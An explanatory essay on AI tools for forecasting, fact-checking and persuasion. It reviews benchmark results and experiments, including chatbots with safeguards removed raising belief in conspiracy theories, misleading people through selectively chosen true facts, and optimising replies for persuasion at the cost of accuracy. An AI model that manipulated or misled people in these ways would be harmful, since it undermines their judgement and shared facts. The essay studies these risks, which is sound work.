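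Protective tools are easiest to assess when they act directly on the problem and everyone can agree whether they worked. Encryption that withstands quantum computers meets both conditions quite well, because it addresses a specific future threat to secret communications and experts can test it before the threat arrives. Forecasting systems and negotiation software are harder to assess because they have many possible users, and their effect on a catastrophe depends on whether people believe a forecast, act on it and pursue decent aims. The same is true of most technologies for collective choice, so the hardest of the five tests for them will often be whether we can be confident that their effect is good. Evidence about a particular use, such as one agency's forecasts or one kind of treaty inspection, is a firmer basis for funding than a general belief that better information or easier agreement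 must help.

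## Tools for forecasting and checking what is true

Epistemic tools help people find out what is true or likely. Forecasting systems are the easiest to assess, because events eventually show how good the forecasts were. But a government can ignore even an excellent forecast. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), by Lukas Finnveden, therefore separates making AI better at finding out what is true from getting people to use its findings and trust them appropriately. Finnveden does not think the work on trust matters less, but accuracy is easier to measure and has the strongest evidence.

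### Making and scoring a forecast

A forecaster needs a question that will have a definite answer. "Will relations between these two countries get worse?" is too vague, but "Will either country expel the other's ambassador before 1 July?" is precise enough. Many forecasters begin with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. If 5 of 50 comparable disputes led to an expulsion, the forecaster starts near 10 percent, adjusts for whatever is unusual about this dispute, and revises the number as news arrives.

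The Brier score measures how far the probabilities were from what happened. It counts an outcome as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, and averages the squared gaps over N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect score is 0. Suppose a forecaster gives three events an 80 percent chance each, and two of them happen. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.64, so the score, which is their average, is 0.24. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, so the one confident miss cancelled nearly all the benefit of the two good forecasts.

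The score also rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is zero only when the forecaster reports the true chance. The term q(1 − q) comes from luck, so skill can't remove it. When the true chance is 70 percent, even a perfect forecaster should expect a score of 0.21. Comparing two people's scores is therefore fair only if they answered the same questions or the scores are adjusted for the questions' difficulty.

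Good forecasters are calibrated, meaning that about 70 percent of the events they rate at 70 percent happen. They also need to tell likely events from unlikely ones, because a forecaster who always quotes the base rate may be well calibrated and still unable to tell which disputes will escalate. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament with hundreds of geopolitical questions, mostly about events less than a year away. A team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won it with volunteers recruited online, the best of whom were called "superforecasters". According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could separate events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters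 could 60 days ahead.

### Combining judgements

A prediction market combines people's judgements through prices. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens trades at 36 cents, the price implies a chance of about 36 percent. A trader who believes the chance is 50 percent expects to make 14 cents on each contract, and buying pushes the price up. People who know more can bet more. But traders want questions that interest them and contracts that pay out soon, so markets cover few of the questions a ministry might ask.

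A panel does without the money. Its organiser collects probabilities and takes their average or median. Under the Brier score, the gain from averaging has an exact size:

error of the average = average error of the members − variance of their forecasts

Suppose three people give 60, 70 and 90 percent to an event that then happens. Scored by squared error, where lower is better, they get 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, an average of 0.087. Their average forecast, 73.3 percent, scores 0.071, and the difference equals the variance of the three forecasts. Since variance is never negative, the average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average. It can score worse than the best forecaster, as it does here, and averaging cannot remove a mistake that everybody shares.

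Adding weak forecasters to a team can make its forecasts worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of AI forecasting bots with professional human forecasters on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. On a scale where zero means bots and humans did equally well and negative scores mean the bots did worse, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

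### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually a general language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, inside software that guides it through research. The top-ranked system on one leading test, made by the company Cassi AI, breaks the question into sub-questions, writes search queries, retrieves recent material and filters it for relevance and date. Several models then each make a forecast, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

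*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example. The blogger asked a system built by the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds would fall by half by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subsidiary agents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it estimated a 7 percent chance for the United States. It explained that several unlikely things would all have to happen, since more than 200 viruses cause colds, fifty years of vaccine research had failed, and few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness.

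Developers can then correct a system's calibration. If events that it rated at 90 percent happened only 80 percent of the time, they can adjust its forecasts downwards. This takes many resolved questions. Developers can give the system a snapshot of past information, change its instructions, and rerun the same forecast as often as they like, which is impossible with a human forecaster. Keeping later knowledge out of the snapshot is difficult, because an article from March may include a correction from June that gives away the answer. Finnveden describes how one research team dealt with this by allowing only a few websites whose dates it could establish, which cut its system off from most of the web.

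AI agents work fast enough to replace some of the guesswork in forecasting with research. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, reports that an agent can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He also writes that agents cannot open some web pages, are sometimes too confident, and sometimes misapply probability or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

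### AI forecasters against skilled humans

ForecastBench is a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in October 2025 the best AI model in its sample, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026 the gap had almost closed, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

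Each round of the test has 500 questions. Software generates half of them from databases of prices, economic statistics, armed conflict and Wikipedia records. The other half come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events, which call for more judgement. The test converts Brier scores into an index on which, as Epoch AI explains, 100 percent is perfect, 50 percent is an uninformed guess and 0 percent is maximally wrong. The conversion is

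index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

On market questions, the scoring first adjusts for difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, reconstructs the calculation. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 on questions where the market price scored 0.1003, so they beat the market by 0.0173. The market's average score over all the questions was 0.0769. Subtracting the superforecasters' lead from that average gives 0.0596, which converts to an index of 75.6. Cassi's system had an index of 76.6 on 11 August 2026.

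A one-point lead could easily be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute tested the hypothesis that Cassi's system and the superforecasters are equally accurate and got a p-value of 0.41, well above the usual 0.05 threshold for rejecting it. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't show a difference in accuracy, though they don't prove that none exists, and the institute regards them as evidence of parity rather than of an AI lead.

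The human side of the comparison is also old. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and AI systems have since answered different ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with a single past measurement of human performance. Good Judgment sells the services of superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute accepts that its statistical method for comparing scores across question sets grows less reliable with time, and it has planned a new human round. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, participants add that AI systems have better access to data on many questions, and that with enough entries, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

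Dominus also notes that competitors on market questions, including the humans, could see a recent market price. Copying this price would have scored about 70.9, yet 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they saw. None clearly beat it after correction for multiple tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The institute's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than guessing, and 68.1 with it. Much of the apparent foresight on these questions may therefore come from the crowd that set the price. The specialised systems might do much better than the basic models without the price, but nobody has tested them both with and without it.

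Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by asking its professionals to forecast again each season. Wilson reports how a team of the best bots did against them.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Did the professionals lead significantly? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
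| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, so the contest was practically a draw, but four of the ten professionals beat every bot. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI systems would overtake its professionals by the middle of 2027, and the results in the table don't make that implausible.

An AI system also won the summer Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, on 5 September 2026. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants forecast things like the price of oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Evidently,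 a skilled forecasting system can now be built cheaply. But the cup is open to anyone, so the humans in it were not necessarily the world's best.

For most users, cost may matter more than a slight difference in accuracy. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A town council that couldn't afford to hire superforecasters to examine its flood plan could afford to use FutureSearch.

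### What the tests leave out

The cup ran for four months, whereas steering, as Cotton-Barratt and Douglas describe it, requires foresight over decades about forces that do not exist yet. One forecaster at the start-up Mantic believes that humans still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have checked.

Policymakers usually want to know what will happen if the government does something. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year before the post appeared. The staff expect gradual improvement but think the systems still trail top superforecasters on these questions. A correct conditional forecast can also mislead policymakers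 about what a policy causes. Governments impose curfews when they expect riots, so riots may be more likely in cities with a curfew even if curfews prevent them. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation, to test whether AI systems can distinguish correlation from causation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and see its effect.

The Brier score is a poor measure of how well someone forecasts rare disasters. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent, and one forecaster says 1 percent while another says 0.1 percent. By the formula above, the tenfold error worsens the second forecaster's expected score by only (0.001 − 0.01)², or 0.000081. It would take about 2,000 independent questions like this before the better forecaster's lead was twice its standard error. We cannot observe that many outcomes for an event like nuclear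 war. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record on elections and oil prices and still be badly wrong about the risks that matter most, without any test revealing it.

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in a tournament on existential risk. By the middle of 2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate. Their accuracy so far is therefore no reason to prefer one group's long-run forecasts to the other's.

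Forecasts of AI progress have an especially poor record. Astral Codex Ten says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous prize problems in mathematics, within the year. Some experts regard these misses as a single run of related errors that may not continue. Others suspect that base rates, which work well for forecasters elsewhere, fail in a field that keeps breaking with its past. If so, forecasting from base rates is weakest for the unprecedented changes that a society trying to steer its future would most need to anticipate.

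Finnveden proposes testing which kinds of argument lead to good forecasts about the next 1 to 12 months, when researchers can soon check the answers, and then applying the lessons to longer periods. He wants lessons that people can understand, such as how well arguments from analogy work, so that they can judge whether those lessons should still hold further ahead. Developers might also train a capable model only on text more than 30, or even 300, years old and ask it to forecast events that have happened since. This would test long-range forecasting directly, but if developers added artificial text because old documents are scarce, they would have to keep modern knowledge out of that text.

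There may also be a limit to how far ahead forecasts can be useful. Weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic. Nobody knows the equivalent limit for politics or technology.

### Checking claims and exploring plans

Most public argument is about what is already true. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes possible AI tools for checking such claims, as well as for forecasting. Reliability tracking would show how often someone's past statements on a topic have proved correct. Provenance tracing would show where a claim came from and how robust it is. Scenario planning would let people explore where a course of action might lead.

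These three tools are sketches of possible products, and no trial results exist for them. Suppose an energy minister announces that a subsidy cut household bills by 12 percent. Working versions of the tools might handle that claim as follows.

| Tool | Input | Processing | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability tracking | The minister's dated statements about energy | Pick out the checkable ones, compare each with what happened, and count the results by topic | A track record beside the new claim, with a warning if the record is bad |
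| Provenance tracing | The 12 percent claim | Follow it from the news story to the press release, the report and the original survey, and look for changes on the way | The chain of sources, with a note that the survey covered 400 homes in one mild winter |
| Scenario planning | A choice between extending and ending the subsidy, with assumptions about fuel prices | Work out several courses of events, estimate their chances, and test which assumptions matter | A comparison of the two choices, with early signs of which scenario is unfolding |

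Track records are hard to compile fairly. If six of the minister's eight checkable statements were true, the record is 75 percent, but with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 90 percent. Politicians could also improve their records by making safe statements and wording doubtful ones vaguely. Scoring them on the probabilities they state would discourage this, but they seldom state any. Track records also have a commercial use for forecasting companies. Preseen is trying to score news pundits so that its system can rely on the more accurate ones.

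Provenance tracing, which follows a claim back to its source, should be easier than judging the source's quality, because a press release can be compared with the survey it quotes. It could also reveal that five apparently independent articles all rely on one survey. An expert or a very capable AI system would still have to judge whether the survey was any good.

Scenario planning depends most on forecasting skill, especially conditional forecasting, where AI systems have done worst. Detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is. If a scenario has five steps, each with an 80 percent chance given the steps before it, the whole story has a 33 percent chance. A planning tool that showed the story without its probability would probably leave readers overconfident.

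Other sketches describe tools to help individuals make decisions. They include briefings on the facts a person needs, a coach that asks questions instead of giving answers, recommendation systems designed to suggest what users would endorse on reflection, and a "guardian angel" that warns people who are about to do something they may regret. These tools would affect collective decisions mainly if ministers or generals used them, or if millions of voters did.

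### Crowd-sourced notes

One of Forethought's sketches extends a tool already used on the social network X, where volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts. The site displays a note after people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. This makes it hard for one political camp to take over the system, but getting those ratings takes time, and bitterly disputed posts may never get a note.

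The timing of a fact-checking note can matter as much as its persuasiveness. Suppose, for illustration, that a note halves the sharing of a post from the moment the note appears. If it appears when 80 percent of the sharing would have happened anyway, it prevents half of the remaining 20 percent, or 10 percent of the total. If it appears after the first 20 percent, it prevents 40 percent of the total. A study that counts only what happens after a note appears will therefore overstate the system's effect, as will one that leaves out misleading posts that never receive a note.

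Forethought would like such notes on all kinds of content, wherever a large proportion of readers find the context helpful. AI systems could draft them within seconds of a post, though human raters would still need time to agree. Letting AI systems do the rating as well would remove that delay, but readers would have to trust the AI systems instead of a varied crowd.

### Questions without an answer key

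A parliament can learn from a forecast how many people a new weapon would probably kill, but not whether it is right to build it. In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), Finnveden lists philosophical questions on which people may soon need help, including which digital minds deserve moral consideration, when people should commit to their views rather than keep deliberating, and how much they should welcome sharing power with others. Mistakes on such questions could become permanent if people acted on them just before some kind of lock-in.

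It is hard to train an AI system to answer ethical questions because there is no answer key. A developer can train a forecasting system by rewarding forecasts that come true. In ethics, a developer could instead reward answers that human judges approve of, but that teaches the system what judges find convincing. Adding more judges does not correct a prejudice they all share, because averaging cannot remove a shared error.

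Checking the finished system is just as hard. If it contradicts nearly every moral philosopher, it may be right about something they all missed, or it may be wrong. People can check a forecast by waiting for the outcome, but they can check a moral conclusion only by examining the argument for it, and the standards they use to judge that argument may be part of the dispute.

Finnveden suggests several partial remedies. An AI system could search a person's stated views for contradictions and point them out. For example, someone who believes that all suffering counts equally but that the suffering of software counts for nothing has to give up at least one of these beliefs, though logic alone does not determine which. An AI system might also learn to present an opposing view so well that its supporters would think the system was one of them, which would let people test their reasoning against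 the best version of the other side. Neither skill depends on the system having the right answer, so developers can train and test both.

Finnveden's more ambitious proposal is to find out which methods of reasoning work on questions with known answers, and then use them on questions without them. For instance, experimenters could identify arguments that persuade people equally well whether the conclusion is true or false, and teach an AI system to flag them. Finnveden is optimistic that such lessons would carry over to philosophy. Some probably would, since a misleading statistic is misleading in a moral argument too. But a method could work well on elections and badly on the moral status of digital minds, and nobody could confirm that it had carried over, because there are no known answers to check it against. Finnveden also warns that people whose moral deliberation goes wrong may come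 to approve of where it led them. AI help with philosophy therefore seems most useful for exposing hidden assumptions and weak arguments, and least dependable for deciding which conclusion is right.

### From a better answer to a better decision

An accurate answer improves a decision only if somebody asks the right question, the answer reaches the people in charge, and they believe it and act on it. Suppose a warning system is right 80 percent of the time and ministers act on one warning in five, whether it is right or wrong. They then act on a correct warning in 16 percent of cases. Raising the accuracy to 90 percent would increase this to 18 percent, while getting ministers to act on two warnings in five would increase it to 32 percent. But they would then also act on wrong warnings in 8 percent of cases instead of 4, so the aim has to be for ministers to trust warnings in proportion to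 how reliable they are.

Good forecasting methods existed long before AI systems could use them, but few institutions adopted them. Finnveden guesses that this is because professions change slowly and the methods, though useful, didn't give outsiders enough of an advantage to displace experienced professionals. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily because people are used to measuring AI systems numerically and the systems will have other advantages over human experts. *Telling the Future* suggests that the main challenge may now be working out how to use accurate forecasts. For example, a minister who learns that the chance of a drought is 30 percent still has to decide whether that justifies a new reservoir.

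Distrust can be reasonable, since few officials can check how a company trained its model, and an opposition party has little reason to trust one that the government controls. Finnveden suggests that evaluators with different political affiliations could each test the same system or train their own, and that people would gain confidence if the results agreed. Someone without time for the technical details could then rely on the evaluator they already trust. AI developers could also publish how they trained a system, or have it set out its reasoning in steps that others can check.

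Misplaced trust may be harder to notice, because it builds on real success. A cabinet might rely on a system's forecast for the next 30 years because the system has predicted oil prices well, even though it has no record on such long forecasts. A clear explanation adds to this trust, but a system can explain a bad forecast clearly, and AI systems can also persuade people of falsehoods. Finnveden proposes a test in which one team makes an AI adviser as subtly misleading as possible, and researchers see whether the people it advises notice. If they accept terrible forecasts, the adviser's good record on ordinary questions would not justify relying on it in a rare crisis.

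Access will be unequal, at least at first. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are normally the quickest buyers, and he expects AI systems to crowd ordinary traders out of the prediction markets. Low prices should eventually spread the basic tools widely. The best ones may stay with whoever controls the newest models or can pay for private data, and Mantic already feeds its system paywalled specialist datasets. The worry for collective choice is that a government or an AI company could foresee how its critics will respond while they cannot foresee its next move. Finnveden therefore wants AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful tools at about the same time, so that they can check one another.

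Some leaders would rather not see accurate forecasts. A minister who promised a popular project doesn't want to hear that it will fail, and a written warning makes it harder to plead ignorance later. Ordinary people have similar motives, and some may ask their AI assistants to shield them from views they find repugnant, including correct ones. Finnveden attributes most of the risk of human extinction to mistakes that hardly anyone in power wants to make. He estimates that the chance of AI systems taking over would fall by more than half if people held well-calibrated beliefs about that danger. This is one person's guess, and it assumes that people who understood the danger would act on it. But two governments could accept the same alarming forecast and still race each other because neither trusts the other to stop.

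He thinks the best chance to overcome wilful ignorance comes before anyone knows what the tools will show, because people who expect a method to vindicate them have a reason to endorse it. Rival parties could agree now on how to test an AI adviser and which disputes to consult it about, while neither knows whom the answers will embarrass. The losing side could still reject the result, but it would have to explain why it had earlier considered the method sound.

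## Tools for persuasion

An AI system that can research a forecast in ten minutes can just as quickly research an argument for whatever its operator wants people to believe. Persuasion tools, like forecasting and fact-checking tools, affect collective choices by influencing what people believe, but someone has picked the conclusion in advance. They include advertisements and AI-written articles, though most recent experiments have been on chatbots that argue with one person at a time.

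### How a chatbot changes a belief

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement, for example about housing policy, from 0 to 100. They discuss it with a chatbot by text and then rate it again. A randomly chosen control group has no persuasive conversation, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports experiments of this kind with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the persuasive effect averaged 9.4 points across versions of the chatbot.

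The volume of factual claims mattered most. A chatbot told only to be persuasive shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and one told to supply facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Storytelling and other psychological persuasion techniques did less well, and some did worse than no set technique. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

Tailoring the argument to the person mattered much less than many people had feared. Giving the system someone's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and party, added only 0.4 points on average. But even without such data, a chatbot can adapt to the person by answering their objections as they raise them. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, though part of that gap may be because the chatbot could say much more.

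Developers can also train a system specifically to persuade. In one study, researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model that predicted how far each possible reply would shift the listener. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the second model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. The researchers estimated that ten times more computing power in basic training would add only 1.6 points. Training for persuasion is also convenient because a developer learns within minutes whether someone changed their mind, but may need years to learn whether the new opinion was correct.

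### Evidence and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes two ways of changing a mind. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence, and works only if they hold up under the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation gets around that scrutiny, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Testing whether a method works equally well for a false conclusion is one practical way to tell how much it depends on the truth.

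Early results on using AI to reduce belief in conspiracy theories were encouraging. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked believers to describe a theory and their evidence for it, which GPT-4 Turbo then rebutted. Belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the AI's claims as true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

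*Science* later warned readers about errors in the study. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding mistake had added spurious rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data. The main analysis now covers 2,044 believers, and the reduction in belief is still about 20 percent. The method has also worked on new topics. ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, reported that short AI dialogues reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) applied the method to theories about events that were still developing.

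These studies did not test whether the same method could spread false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for it. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. People also rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger. But 16 percent of those who heard the case against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it.

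Telling the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it much less persuasive when it argued for a theory, raising belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11.0. In some conversations the model started by defending the theory and ended up arguing against it. The remaining increase in belief came partly from true facts that the model selected or juxtaposed to suggest a false conclusion, a practice known as paltering. Fact-checkers who examine claims one at a time will often miss this.

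Making models more persuasive also tends to make them less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 78 percent of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate under other instructions, but only 62 percent were when they told it to pack in information. The most persuasive combination of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30 percent of the claims it produced were inaccurate. However, telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors are probably a by-product of making so many claims. Giving listeners so much apparent evidence that they have no time to check it is uncomfortably close to manipulation.

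### AI against skilled humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including debaters and canvassers, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research, and the best could win £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

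| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best online workers, from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from their own experiment, while the other rows use the AI systems' average over three experiments. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness improved too little to distinguish from chance.

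The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. Under the restriction, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Speed, length and the number of claims all changed together, so it is unclear which mattered most. Across all the groups, though, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

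Another experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser by about 7 pence. Participants gave up real money, but donating part of a small bonus is very different from changing one's vote.

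### How long it lasts and whom it describes

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. 2,782 people rated the political issues a second time, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

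Repeated contact could make up for some of the fading. Suppose, for illustration, that each conversation adds 10 points and 40 percent of the accumulated effect remains a month later. With one conversation a month, the effect just after each conversation would eventually level off at

10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 16.7 points

and would fall to 6.7 just before the next. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first. People might get bored or suspicious, or they might come to trust the chatbot more, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave the question to future research.

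Unlike voters, who could ignore such a discussion, the participants received about £12 an hour to take part. Many took part several times, and the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, including divisions by age and politics, so it probably does not depend on one unusual kind of participant. Still, people who would never volunteer for such a conversation may respond differently. Nationality also matters, as Akbulut and colleagues found clear differences between India and the two Western countries they tested, though they also cite experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI systems persuaded voters.

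### From one mind to a collective choice

In an election, reach matters as much as persuasiveness. If party A talks to a share r of the electorate and wins over a share f of those people from party B, the gap between the parties changes by 2 × r × f, since each convert takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. When both parties do this,

change in the gap = 2 × (r_A × f_A − r_B × f_B)

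For example, if A reaches 10 percent of voters and converts 2 percent of them while B does nothing, A gains 0.4 percentage points on B. That would decide only a close election. If B does the same, the gap does not change.

Persuasion could also help leaders keep the cooperation of their staff and citizens. A government or company that plans something shameful depends on officials who might refuse or leak. If their employer controls the AI system that briefs and advises them, it can use that system to argue with each of them in private, every day. A government could do the same to citizens through a national chatbot, and persuading people usually takes fewer resources than coercing them. The experiments above involved strangers online, so they are weak evidence of how well this would work on somebody who knows the organisation from the inside.

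The companies that supply the models could themselves influence politics, without anyone hiring them to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign could use the best AI, its developers could still decide which positions it will argue for. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that language models now often replace search engines in selecting the information people receive.

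A society can also lose the shared facts it needs to make joint decisions. Two parties that want different things can bargain over a carbon tax if they agree on how much it raised last year. If their supporters rely on different AI systems that give incompatible accounts, the parties have to settle the facts before they can discuss the policy, and they may no longer have a source that both accept.

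### Harm without intent, harm by design

Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026), on how AI affects people's ability to work out what is true, distinguishes unintended harm from deliberate harm. Much of the unintended harm comes from quantity and speed. AI can produce masses of plausible but wrong material in fields where it cannot help people check it. If ideas also spread faster, attention-grabbing ones may increasingly beat true ones. People might grow attached to an early, flawed tool and ignore a better one, or lose the habit of thinking critically because a machine does it for them.

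Deliberate harm includes mass propaganda, slightly biased models, and campaigns to discredit anyone who might expose a lie. Flooding the public with technical reports can also hide an important fact without anyone denying it. Forethought expects some people to try such tactics because states and industries have often used them, from Soviet propaganda to the tobacco lobby. AI also offers a new opportunity, since it is easier to alter many copies of one system than to win over many independent newspapers. Deliberate and unintended harm can be hard to separate, because a company that trains its assistant to increase profits may bias it without ever deciding to mislead anyone.

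Forethought's main concern is that these changes could reinforce themselves. People who reason well can recognise good sources and tools, which help them reason even better. People with distorted information are worse at noticing the distortion. AI adds another feedback loop because developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote. Early systems also shape what users expect, which affects what companies find worth building.

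A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Let d be the distance of a society's judgement above or below its usual level, and suppose that each round of feedback multiplies that distance by a. After n rounds it is

aⁿ × d

If a is 1.1, the distance grows to 2.6 times its original size after ten rounds, whether the society started slightly above or below its usual level. If a is 0.9, the distance shrinks to about a third. In the past, something seems to have kept societies from reaching either extreme. Forethought suggests that deceiving a whole population took many willing helpers and provoked opposition, and that people gradually adapted to new kinds of deception. Automation could replace the helpers, and AI might change things faster than people can adapt. Both changes would increase a, but nobody has measured whether it exceeds 1.

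In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, people trusted AI more after it argued for a conspiracy theory, so the system did not lose trust by misleading them. But when Costello and colleagues asked people to draft social media posts, AI arguments against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it from the three models that usually complied raised that share by only 4 to 9 points, and none of those increases was statistically significant. People seem more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they privately believe. That would slow the spread of false claims from person to person, but it would not stop a chatbot that talks to everyone directly from spreading them.

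### Scarce attention and rival messages

Sceptics about mass persuasion argue that changing a person's mind is easier in an experiment than in a real campaign. Political advertisements have small effects, most people have little interest in politics, and a campaign must first get them to talk to its chatbot. Messages tend to differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. Opposing campaigns also cancel each other out, as in the formula above.

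The experiments support much of this. Months after a conversation that participants were paid to have, the effect was 1.9 points, which suggests that one encounter with a campaign's chatbot will rarely decide a vote. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves described attention as a critical bottleneck in 2025. Campaigns reportedly already use AI to text with voters, but voters can delete the messages.

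The argument is weaker for general-purpose assistants. Hundreds of millions of people talk to one every week, sometimes about politics, because they find it useful. Whoever controls the assistant does not have to buy their attention, and no rival can reply within the same conversation. Even if two campaigns cancel out, the public ends up believing more falsehoods when each campaign makes dozens of claims and a third of them are false, though the votes may come out as they would have anyway. On this evidence, the most worrying persuasion tool is a slightly biased assistant that people consult for years, but the existing experiments tested single conversations with openly one-sided chatbots.

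### Disclosure, testing and warnings

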